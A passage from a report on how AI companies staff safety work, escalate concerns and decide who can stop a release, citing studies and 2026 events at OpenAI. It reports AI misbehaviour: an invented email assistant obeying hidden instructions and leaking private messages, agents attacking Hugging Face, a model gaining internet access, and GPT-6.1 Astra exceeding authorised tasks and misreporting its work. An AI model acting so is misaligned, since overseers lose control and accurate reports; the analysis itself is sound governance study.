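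No study seems to have directly compared stand-downs with standing allowances of time for safety work. Microsoft's experience suggests using a stand-down to clear the backlog and train everybody, then a standing allowance to stop the backlog from returning. A company that has only the allowance can list what it would repair if development stopped for a month, and a long list means the allowance is too small.

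### Uniform rules and rules scaled to risk

A rule that gives every release the same assessment is easy to explain, and a team can't avoid it by describing its product as harmless. But it wastes time on trivial changes, and people who fill in the same long form for a new button colour and a new AI agent will soon stop reading the questions.

Scaling the work to the risk saved the hypothetical team 360 days a year, based on 24 releases a year. Microsoft did this when it limited the mandatory lifecycle to products where an attack could do more damage. Anthropic did the same after its summer pause, when it restarted most of its training but kept some high-risk environments closed until a person could review each one.

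The time saved depends on sorting the releases correctly. A team under pressure has an incentive to call its release low-risk, and even small changes can be dangerous. For example, an engineer might need only an afternoon to let the email assistant send messages as well as draft them. A company can reduce the problem by basing the categories on facts that are hard to dispute, such as whether the system can act without a person's approval or reads text from strangers. Somebody outside the team should also check a sample of the low-risk releases. In the example, giving the full 25-day assessment to two of the 18 would add 40 days, which still leaves most of the saving.

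### Courses and mentoring

Companies also have to choose how to use training hours. Online courses are popular because one recording can serve every employee. Several educators told Madaio and colleagues that live teaching in small groups works better, particularly for social questions such as who a product might harm, because people can debate and ask questions about their own work. One of these educators acknowledged that "self-study scales, that's the main asset of it".

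Company size is a weaker reason than it sounds for replacing live safety classes with videos. If a company with 8,000 engineers gives each of them one four-hour class in a group of eight, it needs 1,000 classes, or 4,000 hours of teaching. That is a year's work for two or three full-time instructors, plus preparation. The engineers spend 32,000 hours in total, and would spend the same time on a four-hour video, so leaving out the teacher saves very little by comparison. Cutting the course to five minutes saves much more, and that may be the real reason companies choose videos.

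*Using Case Studies to Teach Responsible AI to Industry Practitioners* describes workshops, developed with Meta, in which staff work through interactive cases. In an experiment, McNamara and colleagues found tentative evidence that real examples help.

Mentoring teaches people while they work on their own product. *The Conduit by which Change Happens* (Solyst, Wilcox and Madaio, 2025) describes workshops with 21 people who teach responsible AI in industry, and reports that staff keep learning from one another during the important phases of the work. A mentor can show an engineer why a test result looks wrong, which a general course can't do. But mentoring depends on who is available and what they believe. Participants in the interviews by Madaio and colleagues mentioned team leads who shut discussion down, and said that mentors also pass on their values. The time spent mentoring is also easy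 to overlook, because it comes out of an experienced person's week and rarely appears in a plan.

A team could sensibly give everybody a short live course, so that people share a vocabulary and know when to ask for help, and then mentor the few who will carry out assessments. In the invented team, each of the five assessors could train one colleague over a year by working on assessments together, which would double the number of assessors. There is little evidence for any of this. Educators told Madaio and colleagues that they judged their courses partly by anecdotes and testimonials, because they had no good way to test whether people had become better at foreseeing harm.

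Some of the skills people need aren't technical. Learners wanted to know how to raise a concern with a manager, and the educators found that hard to teach. An engineer may run a test correctly and see a bad result, but not know how to bring it up in a meeting about the launch date.

### Signs that the time is missing

The clearest sign that teams lack time for safety work is that they fill in assessment forms in the last days before a release. A company can check for this in its existing records by comparing the date a team opened each assessment with the launch date. If most teams start in the final week, the assessment can no longer affect the design, and the schedule probably never had room for it. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) describes product groups consulting ethics teams so late that the ethics teams had the support or authority for only a few of the necessary fixes.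 Sometimes the ethics staff asked for a delay and the manager in charge refused.

Identical answers on the assessment forms for different products suggest that people are copying them. A long series of assessments that never changed anything also suggests copying, although a team that designs carefully may have little left to change. Practitioners in several of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed feared that their work was becoming a "check-the-box" exercise because they lacked resources, so a manager could learn a good deal by asking the people who do the work.

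Approvals without comments are equally suspect, especially when the workload is rising and the number of reviewers isn't. Reviewers who are short of time may also dismiss warnings. Each month, a second person can recheck a few of the automated flags that a reviewer marked as false alarms. A rising error rate would suggest that the reviewer has too many flags to judge.

Training records can overstate what employees have learned. A company can have a 100% completion rate and still have employees who can't name any of its principles. A better test is to give a few people a finished assessment that contains a serious mistake and see whether they find it.

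Finally, a manager can look at who does the work and when. If the same two people carry out every assessment, often in the evening, the team is relying on their goodwill and will lose the process when they leave. Executives may not realize the team is short of time unless somebody tells them how the assessments get done, because the forms arrive complete and on schedule.

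## Moving safety information between teams and up to executives

Executives who see only completed forms need another way to learn what testers have found. Teams also need to share findings with one another, because a weakness found in one product may exist in several. Large companies often give this job to particular employees, whom Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) call "ethics owners" in *Owning Ethics*. The researchers interviewed 17 people who held such a role or had made it a personal mission. Nearly all led teams or held senior posts, at companies with more than 1,000 employees and a headquarters or sizeable office in California.

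Many interviewees struggled to say where in the company an ethics owner belonged. An ethics owner might report to an executive who mostly handles internal matters, such as the chief technical officer, or to one who also deals with people outside the company, such as the chief legal counsel. The reporting line probably affects what happens to a warning. A technical officer can have engineers change the product, while a lawyer will first ask whether the company is liable and may want fewer people to write about the problem. One interviewee said that as companies mature, responsibility moves up from engineering managers who acted for ethical reasons to boards, senior executives and general counsels who worry about the risk to the company. Senior people can do more about a problem, but they depend on others to tell them about it.

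### Four ways to arrange the work

The table compares the usual arrangements for a company with 20 product teams. The staff numbers are invented. A safety champion is a member of a product team who also passes safety knowledge and questions between that team and specialists.

| Arrangement | Who reports to whom | Cost | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central office | Specialists report to a head of safety, who reports to an executive outside the product groups | 6 full-time specialists | They hear of problems late, and product teams may not know they exist |
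| Specialists in product teams | Each specialist reports to the manager of the product | 20 full-time specialists | The manager who wants the launch also decides the specialist's promotion, and nobody compares products |
| Part-time safety champions | Engineers report to their usual managers and take questions to a central specialist | 10% of 20 engineers' time, equal to 2 full-time jobs, plus training | The hours disappear before a deadline, and the work may earn no credit |
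| Steering committee | Heads of product, research, law and safety report to the chief executive or the board | 8 senior people for 2 hours a month, or 192 hours a year | Members see only what others bring them, usually in summary |

A central office can compare problems across the company, but it is removed from daily work. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers at technology companies. The researchers also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one of them had heard of a responsible AI or AI ethics team at their company. Six acquaintances are too few to establish how common this is, but people can't bring concerns to an office they don't know exists. A director in the study, whom the researchers call Siva, said that small teams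 could not keep auditing every product. His concern is reasonable, since each central specialist in the table would have to cover more than three teams.

Specialists inside product teams see problems early enough to change the design. Microsoft moved most of its ethics and society team into other groups in 2022 and laid off the rest in 2023, though it kept its central Office of Responsible AI. Moving specialists into other groups can spread expertise, but those who report only to product managers have nobody to turn to when those managers disagree with them.

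The best evidence on champions comes from people who did the work without the title. In *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness*, Deng, Yildirim and colleagues (2023) used interviews and workshops to study 23 practitioners from 17 companies, all of whom had worked on fairness with colleagues in other jobs. Data scientists and engineers tended to judge a model by its outputs, while designers and product managers knew what worried users but could not always turn that into a test. One product manager used regular team meetings to go through a model's false positives and false negatives with everyone. A machine learning engineer wrote a crash course on fairness in her spare time, and her company later gave it to all new employees.

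Most of the participants' employers did not count this work in annual evaluations, and leaders often overlooked it. A company that wants champions therefore has to put the role in their job descriptions and reduce their other work, or it will get only the time that volunteers can spare.

Some of Ali and colleagues' interviewees worked at companies where a committee reviewed any product that an early impact assessment had marked as a sensitive use. They mostly approved of these reviews because the committee caught problems that less experienced teams had missed. OpenAI gave its Safety Advisory Group a larger role in 2025. According to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, the company put all its safety governance under this committee, whose leaders serve one-year terms, and spread its work on catastrophic risks across several teams. The company wanted to combine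 continuity with fresh views. New leaders may notice problems that their predecessors had come to overlook, but they need time to learn which reports to distrust.

Safety champions, a central office and a committee with the authority to act work better together. Rakova and colleagues cite research on corporate privacy by Bamberger and Mulligan, who recommended expertise within business units, a senior specialist who works across them and a regular place on the board's agenda. If AI safety resembles privacy in this respect, a company would need the champions to find problems, the central office to compare them and the committee to act on them.

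Teams can also add safety questions to a review process that already exists. In the 2023 study by Deng and colleagues, one company repeatedly rejected a data scientist's fairness checklist. The data scientist's team then added fairness questions to a privacy questionnaire that every product team already had to complete before launch. More people from other teams soon asked to work on fairness. But the data scientist doubted that this could last and wanted senior leaders to fund the work directly.

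### One concern, from an engineer to the chief executive

Suppose an engineer tests the email assistant from the earlier example on 1,000 emails that contain hidden instructions. The assistant obeys 14 of them, and in three of those cases it sends a private message to a stranger.

1. The engineer decides whether to report the result. It may be a fault in her test, and checking would take a day she doesn't have. She can drop the concern here, and nobody else will know it existed.
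2. She tells her team lead that the assistant leaked private messages. He has seen false alarms before and asks her to repeat the test after Thursday's deadline, which delays the report by a week.
3. The team lead writes to the engineering manager that the assistant resists hidden instructions 98.6% of the time. The figure is correct, but he has softened the concern by leaving out the leaks.
4. The engineering manager tells the head of product that security testing is nearly complete and a fix is under way. She softens it again, because she expects to have the fix before anyone asks.
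5. The head of product has one line for each product in his monthly summary. He tells the chief executive that the launch is on schedule, and so drops the concern.

Nobody in this chain lied. But if customers receive 10 million emails a day and one in 10,000 contains such an attack, the assistant will send about three private messages to strangers every day. The chief executive would probably have delayed the launch if she had seen that figure.

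People also deliberately soften concerns so that others will listen. Kate, a researcher in the study by Ali and colleagues, rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product. This got her cooperation, but a manager who hears a safety concern described as a quality problem may treat it as an ordinary fault to fix after launch. In the 2023 study by Deng and colleagues, a product manager scored models from 1 to 10 because engineers dislike low scores. Others in the study relied on numbers even though they thought numbers left out much of what fairness means. Widder (2024) argues in *Epistemic Power, Objectivity and Gender in AI Ethics Labor* that this preference for numbers makes people's lived experience seem a less legitimate part of ethics work. In the invented case, the engineering manager received the 98.6% figure but not the three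 leaked messages.

### Why good news travels better

The managers in the example all had reasons to say less. Passing on a warning, like running a safety test, has an immediate downside and usually no visible benefit. A manager who passes one on faces an awkward meeting and perhaps a delayed launch. Reporting good news has no such downside, so executives hear nearly all of it.

Many serious concerns can fail to reach the chief executive even when each person along the way usually passes them on. If four people in turn decide whether to pass on a serious concern, and each does so 70% of the time, she hears about 24% of them (0.7⁴). If one launch in five has a serious problem and she hears nothing about a particular launch, the chance that it has one is still about 16%, not much lower than the original 20%. She will put that chance close to zero if she assumes that her staff would have told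 her.

Siva seems to have made this mistake. When the researchers asked whether he had ever noticed an ethical problem close to a launch or after one, he said his company was "well-managed" and such issues "rarely surface". Academics had repeatedly criticised the part of the company he worked in for racial bias in its algorithms. This is only one interview, and he may have been protecting his employer's reputation. But a director who takes an absence of reports as a sign of safety has little reason to look for problems.

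Executives may also demand more proof for bad news than for good news. James, an intern at a company that made money from user engagement, worked on making its AI products more responsible through measures that slowed users down. His team had to show that the company would lose more money without the measures than with them, and he saw no evidence strong enough to show this while there. An executive who requires proof of harm before acting, but doesn't require proof of safety before launching, will decide most uncertain cases in favour of launching. Metcalf and colleagues also cite an experiment by Fleischman and others (2017), in which managers were less likely to intervene in subordinates' unethical behaviour when they thought it benefited the company financially.

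If a second channel bypasses these managers and independently catches half of the serious concerns, the chief executive in the example will hear about 62% of them instead of 24%. Campos and colleagues propose something similar: one named person responsible for each risk, a board that oversees how senior managers handle risk, and auditors isolated from peer pressure who can challenge decisions. The channels have to be independent, because auditors who read only the monthly summaries will miss the same problems.

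An executive can also change what managers send her by asking for the engineer's original description of the worst result alongside the summary. She could then reply to the engineer herself. In the example, the description would have needed only one sentence about leaked private messages.

### What an engineer can afford to say

Some concerns are much easier to raise than others. *It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 115 people, most of them working software engineers, and interviews with 21 of them about ethical concerns they had had at work. Many did not work on AI. One had reported a possible error in a simulation used for construction crane safety. Serious crane accidents had recently made everybody nervous, and the company investigated and found a data-entry mistake. Another worked for a payday lender and objected to the business itself. He said,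 "It's not really a concern you can raise", because raising it amounted to asking the founders to close the company.

A reporting process that handles a leak in an email assistant well may do nothing for a researcher who thinks her company should not build its next model at all. The AI engineer who finds the leak is in a position like the crane engineer's, while the researcher is closer to the payday lender's employee.

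Money, immigration status, workplace culture and the company's incentives also limited what engineers could do. An engineer whose visa depends on her job risks more by annoying her manager than a colleague with citizenship and savings does. Widder and colleagues studied volunteers, so their results can't show how common any of this is. IT Brew's *what to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) describes a separate survey of 421 developers, more than half of whom had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. Executives have probably heard about very little of this regret, though regret is not the same as a safety concern.

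Staff whose job is to report problems are especially vulnerable. Dave, who had started AI ethics work at his previous company, told Ali and colleagues that he left because he would have been the person to find a problem just before a launch, with no protection if he reported it. Several interviewees said the pressure was worse for people from marginalised backgrounds, and many mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google was widely reported. The researchers approached more than 150 people, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements, legal advice or worries about privacy. The study therefore probably misses some of the people with the most to lose, although people with grievances may have been more eager to talk.

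### Non-disparagement terms and the law

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned, which for many were most of their wealth. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares, that he had not known about the clause and that he was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents with similar terms, signed by executives, including him. Within days OpenAI removed the terms and released most former employees from their promises.

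These terms also affected current employees. An employee who expects to sign such a promise can foresee that she could never explain a resignation over safety, so threatening to resign gives her less influence. It is also troubling that Altman may not have known about the terms, because that would mean the chief executive had not heard about a policy that affected everyone who left.

California passed SB 53 in September 2025. Since January 2026, it has barred developers of the most powerful models from punishing certain employees who report a danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager with power over them or power to investigate. It protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial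 danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

The largest developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company, and must update the employee every month and officers and directors every quarter. This creates a second channel, so a report can reach the board without passing through four managers. However, an ordinary product engineer who discovers a danger may not count as one of these employees, though California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report illegal conduct. SB 53 also doesn't list outside evaluators or journalists among the people employees may report to.

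### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that the company suspected them of leaking details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had exchanged disappearing messages with the outside researcher. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that the investigation began after a September article described the design of OpenAI's Astra model.

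OpenAI said the three researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its 9 October statement, in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, refers to a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. The company wrote that it does not dismiss employees for raising concerns and is very forgiving of mistakes made in good faith.

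The researchers dispute this, and Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* reports that each gave a different account of what OpenAI had told them. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, the evaluator OpenAI had invited to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. He was OpenAI's main technical contact for that investigation and said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni said he was told that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing company secrets. Wang said she was told that she had accessed an executive's email. She said that OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting, that she had asked the company to remove it, and that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it within minutes.

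The three safety researchers OpenAI fired had argued inside the company against new model designs that could make an AI system's reasoning harder to monitor, and Korbak, one of the three, believes this is why he lost his job. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) describes a letter to OpenAI's oversight groups in which they said they feared the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to speak freely. David Robinson, another member of OpenAI's safety staff, had resigned publicly a few days earlier.

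The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A company has real reasons to protect its designs and keep employment matters private. Anthropic recently gave METR staff access similar to an employee's, but told its own employees not to share model architectures with METR. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes an earlier post in which Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI does and glad he was allowed to say so. This suggests that OpenAI tolerated a good deal of open criticism, but it doesn't rule out retaliation for the researchers' campaign on model designs.

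OpenAI's remaining employees have to decide what to report without knowing whether the company retaliated. As Understanding AI points out, a company that had retaliated would have strong incentives to hide it, so OpenAI's denial does little to reassure them. Cautious employees will avoid anything that resembles what the three did, including the contact with outside evaluators that OpenAI says it wants. OpenAI could reduce this damage without revealing its designs by publishing a list of what staff may share with evaluators, as Anthropic has partly done, and by letting an independent investigator examine the evidence and report whether safety concerns played any part.

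A court might require the company to explain more. Under SB 53, if an employee shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. The researchers' internal warnings might count as protected reports if they concerned a specific enough danger, but their conversations with outside organisations probably would not count.

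### Informal networks

Much of the information in these studies moved through personal contacts. Before Dave presented results to a product team, he found out which members had the most influence and made sure they would attend. A friend on another team can answer a question in minutes, and an engineer may tell a friend about a vague worry that she would never put on a form. Informal contacts also let people get around a manager who filters bad news. But Ali and colleagues found that ethics workers put the most effort into teams that welcomed them and sometimes gave up on indifferent ones. Problems in the indifferent teams may have been more likely to go unnoticed.

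These networks break when people move. James had three managers in three months and could not find out which projects others had already tried. Suppose two teams stay in touch through one person in each, and each person has an 80% chance of still being in the same job a year later. The link has a 64% chance of lasting a year and a 41% chance of lasting two. With two contacts in each team, the chance of lasting the first year rises to about 92%.

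The October dismissals also had this effect, whatever the reason for them. Korbak had been the main technical contact with METR, and Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor. Their successors will have to rebuild those relationships. OpenAI says it is finalising contracts with outside assessors, which could give the assessors a right to information regardless of whom they know at the company.

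## Deciding who can delay or stop a release

Good contacts and contracts can bring a warning to the right person, but the warning changes little unless someone can delay or stop the release. Companies usually decide whether to do so at the release review. The review's value depends on who can refuse a release and who can overrule that refusal.

### A release review in order

An appendix to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's frontier safety framework, describes such a review step by step. The text dates from April 2025, and in August 2026 OpenAI announced plans to rewrite it.

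1. Staff prepare the evidence. They write one report on what the model can do and another on its safeguards.
2. The Safety Advisory Group reads the reports. It estimates the risk that would remain with the safeguards in place and recommends what to do. It may ask outside experts for their opinion.
3. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, accepts the remaining risk or refuses the release.
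4. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand more information. The board can reverse the decision or order a different course.
5. Staff record the reports, the group's decision and its reasons. Any employee can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, except for highly sensitive parts.

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet laws in California and the European Union. In it, the company also promises to record why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what could invalidate that reasoning. For the invented email assistant, a team might record that the risk is acceptable as long as the assistant can write only to people the customer has written to before. An engineer who later removes that limit can see that the approval no longer covers her product.

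A company should also record why a decision-maker rejected the advice, since an investigator will most want to examine that decision. The record also has some legal weight. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. The fine is small compared with the revenue from a major launch.

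### Why teams comply when skipping blocks the launch

A team can save time by skipping an optional assessment. Suppose an assessment takes three days, and reviewers notice one in ten skipped assessments and delay those launches by ten days. Skipping saves three days and adds an average delay of one day (0.1 × 10), so a manager who cares only about the launch date will skip the assessment. If the release software blocks any product without an approved assessment, skipping saves no time, and the same manager has a reason to start the assessment early. A block therefore works even on managers who don't care about safety, whereas training and charters might not.

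Requiring a named person's approval for a launch also makes clear to everyone who has to act. One interviewee told Rakova and colleagues that fairness concerns at work ran into the question "Whose job is this?"

In August 2026, OpenAI blocked work after tightening security rules for the systems in which it trains and tests models. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president for research and safety, as saying that people would be "unable to proceed with their workloads" until the requirements were met. Researchers who wanted to restart their experiments therefore shared the security staff's aim of meeting the requirements.

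According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI also gives staff 30 minutes to show that an alert is false when monitoring suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary. If they can't, they should pause the work. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, whereas James's company, in the study by Ali and colleagues, put it on those who wanted to slow down. OpenAI later built the stop into its infrastructure. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, on the Chinese technology site IT之家, the company can cut off a research workload's output within 35 seconds of an order, without relying on each research team to build its own switch.

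A block ensures only that a form exists, so someone outside the team also needs the authority to reject bad work. Researchers don't seem to have compared similar teams with and without a block, so the argument for using one is based mainly on incentives.

### Decision rights at four companies

The table draws on frameworks the companies published in 2024 and 2025. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since revised theirs, so some details may have changed.

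| Company | Who advises | Who decides | The board's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designee | Can review and reverse the decision |
| Anthropic | Staff who write the capability and safeguard reports | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer together | Receives the decision, as does the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Google DeepMind | Internal safety and responsibility councils | One or more of these councils, depending on the case | Unclear from outside |
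| Microsoft | Staff who assess the model and recommend | Executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | General oversight |

OpenAI has added safety reviews earlier in a model's life. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI published in November, divides that life into research in sealed-off environments, use by employees, and release to outsiders. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. The added reviews fill a gap, because a model that employees use for practical work can do damage before any customer sees it.

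These reviews may draw on safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes them as structured, evidence-based arguments about risk, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. The team has to argue that the system is safe enough, so a missing test weakens its case. In September OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration, and by November it wrote that it had introduced them, though these were probably early versions.

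OpenAI also wrote in November that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. In the 2025 text, the group reviews every deployment the framework covers. The November wording lets someone other than the group choose which decisions it sees, though the company might have meant only that small decisions don't need the whole committee.

Reporting lines matter when deciding who can delay or stop a release. In July 2026, OpenAI put its safety department under Glaese, according to *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı* in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, argued that safety engineers would now have a say much earlier in model development and launch decisions. That is a sound reason for the change, but the head of safety now has to take objections to Glaese, who is also responsible for research.

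Anthropic's policy of October 2024 required the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to make the final decision. Read literally, this let either of them stop a release by withholding agreement. The officer was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of the company. He had the standing to refuse but also a large interest in Anthropic's success. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 75% for having an executive risk officer. Microsoft got 25% for mentioning a similar role without giving details, and the median across twelve companies was zero.

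Google DeepMind named its councils, but Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts graded nine AI companies, concluded that it was still unclear which of the company's internal bodies could halt a deployment independently of executive leadership. Such a body may exist, but staff should already know which one it is when they need it urgently.

Many companies write down when they would stop development, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists such conditions among the features these policies share. These conditions are of little use if nobody in particular has to act on them, and Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like a pause.

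### Two early tests: Bing and GPT-4o

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve major models before the public could use them. In late 2022, Microsoft reportedly tested an early version of GPT-4 in Bing in India without that approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the trial to the *New York Times* in June 2024. Microsoft at first denied that the trial had used an OpenAI model, then confirmed that Bing had mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4. It said the board had not reviewed the trial beforehand but had approved it later.

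Public accounts don't identify who started the trial. According to the journalist Keach Hagey, OpenAI's directors learned of it by accident when an employee stopped one of them after a board meeting. The joint board had formal authority over the engineers, but they worked for another company and could start a test without its approval. The board's later approval probably made matters worse, because teams at both companies could conclude that they could get permission after starting a test.

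The people in Microsoft's trial were members of the public. Microsoft could say in its defence that starting with a small trial is often careful, but if a company exempts small trials from review, many of its launches will begin as small trials, without review. The rules should specify how many outside users make a trial a release.

OpenAI tested GPT-4o to meet a launch date that its leaders had already set. The company launched the model on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. That July, employees told the *Washington Post* that they had felt pressed to rush a new testing procedure for catastrophic risks, and that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. A member of the team responsible said that the tests had taken a single week and that this was not the best way to do them. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the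 company had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that the testers had nine days, worked up to 20 hours a day and had no time to check their results. It also reported that a later analysis found the model more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. OpenAI's published assessment rated the risk from persuasion as medium, which its rules permitted. The shortened tests may therefore have reached an acceptable answer, but they could hardly have changed the launch date, because a bad result would have arrived only a few days before an event that was already arranged. Executives avoided a delay, but the testers had to work longer hours and were less confident in their results.

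### The pauses of August and September 2026

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI paused internal work on Astra, a model it was preparing for release, until that work met stricter security controls, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. Evaluations had suggested that the model might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, at which the Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI confirmed that classification on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. It had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but in mid-August it was still planning the update.

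After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In September, after a model in training gained limited internet access, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家.

The public accounts attribute these decisions to the company without naming who made them, so an employee reading them would learn that a training run can be stopped, but not who has the authority to stop it. Glaese explained the August rules to journalists, but that doesn't establish who imposed them, or whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended a pause or was only told about it.

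OpenAI acknowledged that the pauses brought significant costs and delays to its frontier research, but it published no total. Help Net Security reports that the new monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed for the model activity it covers. A December post by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI called the pause in training and evaluation a competitive cost, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary. The company had an interest in saying so, because it was asking other developers to accept the same rules and a costly pause makes a company look committed. Even so, it is hard to see how a developer could leave its best models idle for 11 days without losing time or money.

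The pauses are good evidence that executives would accept delay after a serious public failure, but weaker evidence of what they would do after a worrying test result that nobody outside the company knew about.

### Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra

The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra comes closer to that harder test, because OpenAI acted on its own internal results. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model. It had planned to launch it in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) describes tests in which the model went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and sometimes did not accurately report what it had done. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that the model fell short on both points and that safety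 always involves a trade-off.

Jain gave the reasons, but neither account names the person who made the decision. Under the 2025 framework, it would have been the chief executive or a designee. Shortly before its developer conference, OpenAI lost a release that it had meant to build into ChatGPT and its coding product Codex. The lost revenue is unknown, but it was probably less than it would have been a year earlier, because customers could instead use GPT-6 Astra, which the company had begun releasing that same month.

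This is the reverse of the GPT-4o launch, where OpenAI set the date first and made the tests fit. But it doesn't show that OpenAI's review had become strict in two years. By late September the company was under investigation and its agents' behaviour was in the news, so releasing a model that misreported its own actions would have been commercially dangerous as well as unsafe. A launch that OpenAI delays under little public scrutiny would be more useful evidence of a stricter review.

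### Should safety staff have a binding veto?

The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group. At present the group can't delay a decision by refusing to finish its review, because the framework denies it the ability to "filibuster". The leaders also appoint the group's members and chair, so an adviser who objects too often may not be reappointed when her one-year term ends.

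Supporters of a veto argue that executives are the wrong people to judge whether a profitable launch is too risky. The GPT-4o tests support this argument, as does Future of Life Institute's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state attorney general's claim that the company's culture "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". No court has yet tested that claim. Practitioners have asked for something similar to a veto for years. Rakova and colleagues held a workshop at a machine learning conference, and its recommendations included veto power at several levels of an organisation. The participants were self-selected for their interest in responsible AI, so their support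 is unsurprising.

Opponents point out that a safety reviewer gets blamed for a dangerous release but not for blocking a useful one, so she has a reason to object too often. A veto may also let everyone else stop worrying about safety, since it has become another department's job. And executives who can't overrule a committee can still choose its members, understaff it or describe a launch as a minor update that it doesn't need to review. The Bing trial shows how easily a company can bypass a board that has to approve a release.

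The disagreement is largely about how well executives can judge which objections to overrule. Suppose a company makes 50 releases, of which five are dangerous, and the reviewers object to four of the dangerous ones and eight of the 45 safe ones. With a binding veto, the company stops four dangerous releases and delays eight safe ones. If executives overrule half the objections at random, the company on average stops only two dangerous releases and delays four safe ones. The veto is then better if one dangerous release does more harm than two delays, which is very likely for the risks these frameworks cover.

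If executives could recognise the eight mistaken objections, letting them overrule reviewers would work better than the veto, because they would stop the same four releases without delaying any safe ones. Executives sometimes know things that the reviewers don't. But an executive under pressure will be most tempted to overrule objections to the most valuable launches, and a launch's value has no bearing on whether the objection to it is correct. Unless a company publishes a record of past overrules, outsiders can't tell whether its executives are recognising mistaken objections or giving in to pressure.

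The GPT-6.1 case complicates the argument for a veto. The 2025 framework covers biological and chemical, cybersecurity and self-improvement risks, but OpenAI withheld the model because it went beyond its instructions and misreported its work. A committee with a veto limited to those three categories might have had no grounds to block the release, whereas executives with discretion could still stop it. The clause against filibusters has a similar advantage, since it lets leaders halt something dangerous without waiting for a committee.

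A company can keep that advantage by making the veto work in one direction. The chief executive could stop any release alone but could not proceed over the advisory group's objection. Only the board's safety committee could lift the objection, within a fixed period such as 30 days and with written reasons. The board would also have to appoint the group's members, and the release software would have to block any release under objection. This would give the Future of Life Institute most of what it wants and still leave a way to correct a mistaken veto. The weak point is the board, which meets rarely and depends on others for information, as OpenAI's directors discovered after the Bing trial.

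### Reading an exception log

Even a strict company will sometimes let a team postpone a step, for example when a specialist is ill. It should record each exception in a log that anyone in the company can read. The log below is an invented example from the company with the email assistant.

| Product and postponed step | Granted by | Who must finish it | Granted | Expires | Limit until then | Status on 30 June |
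|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
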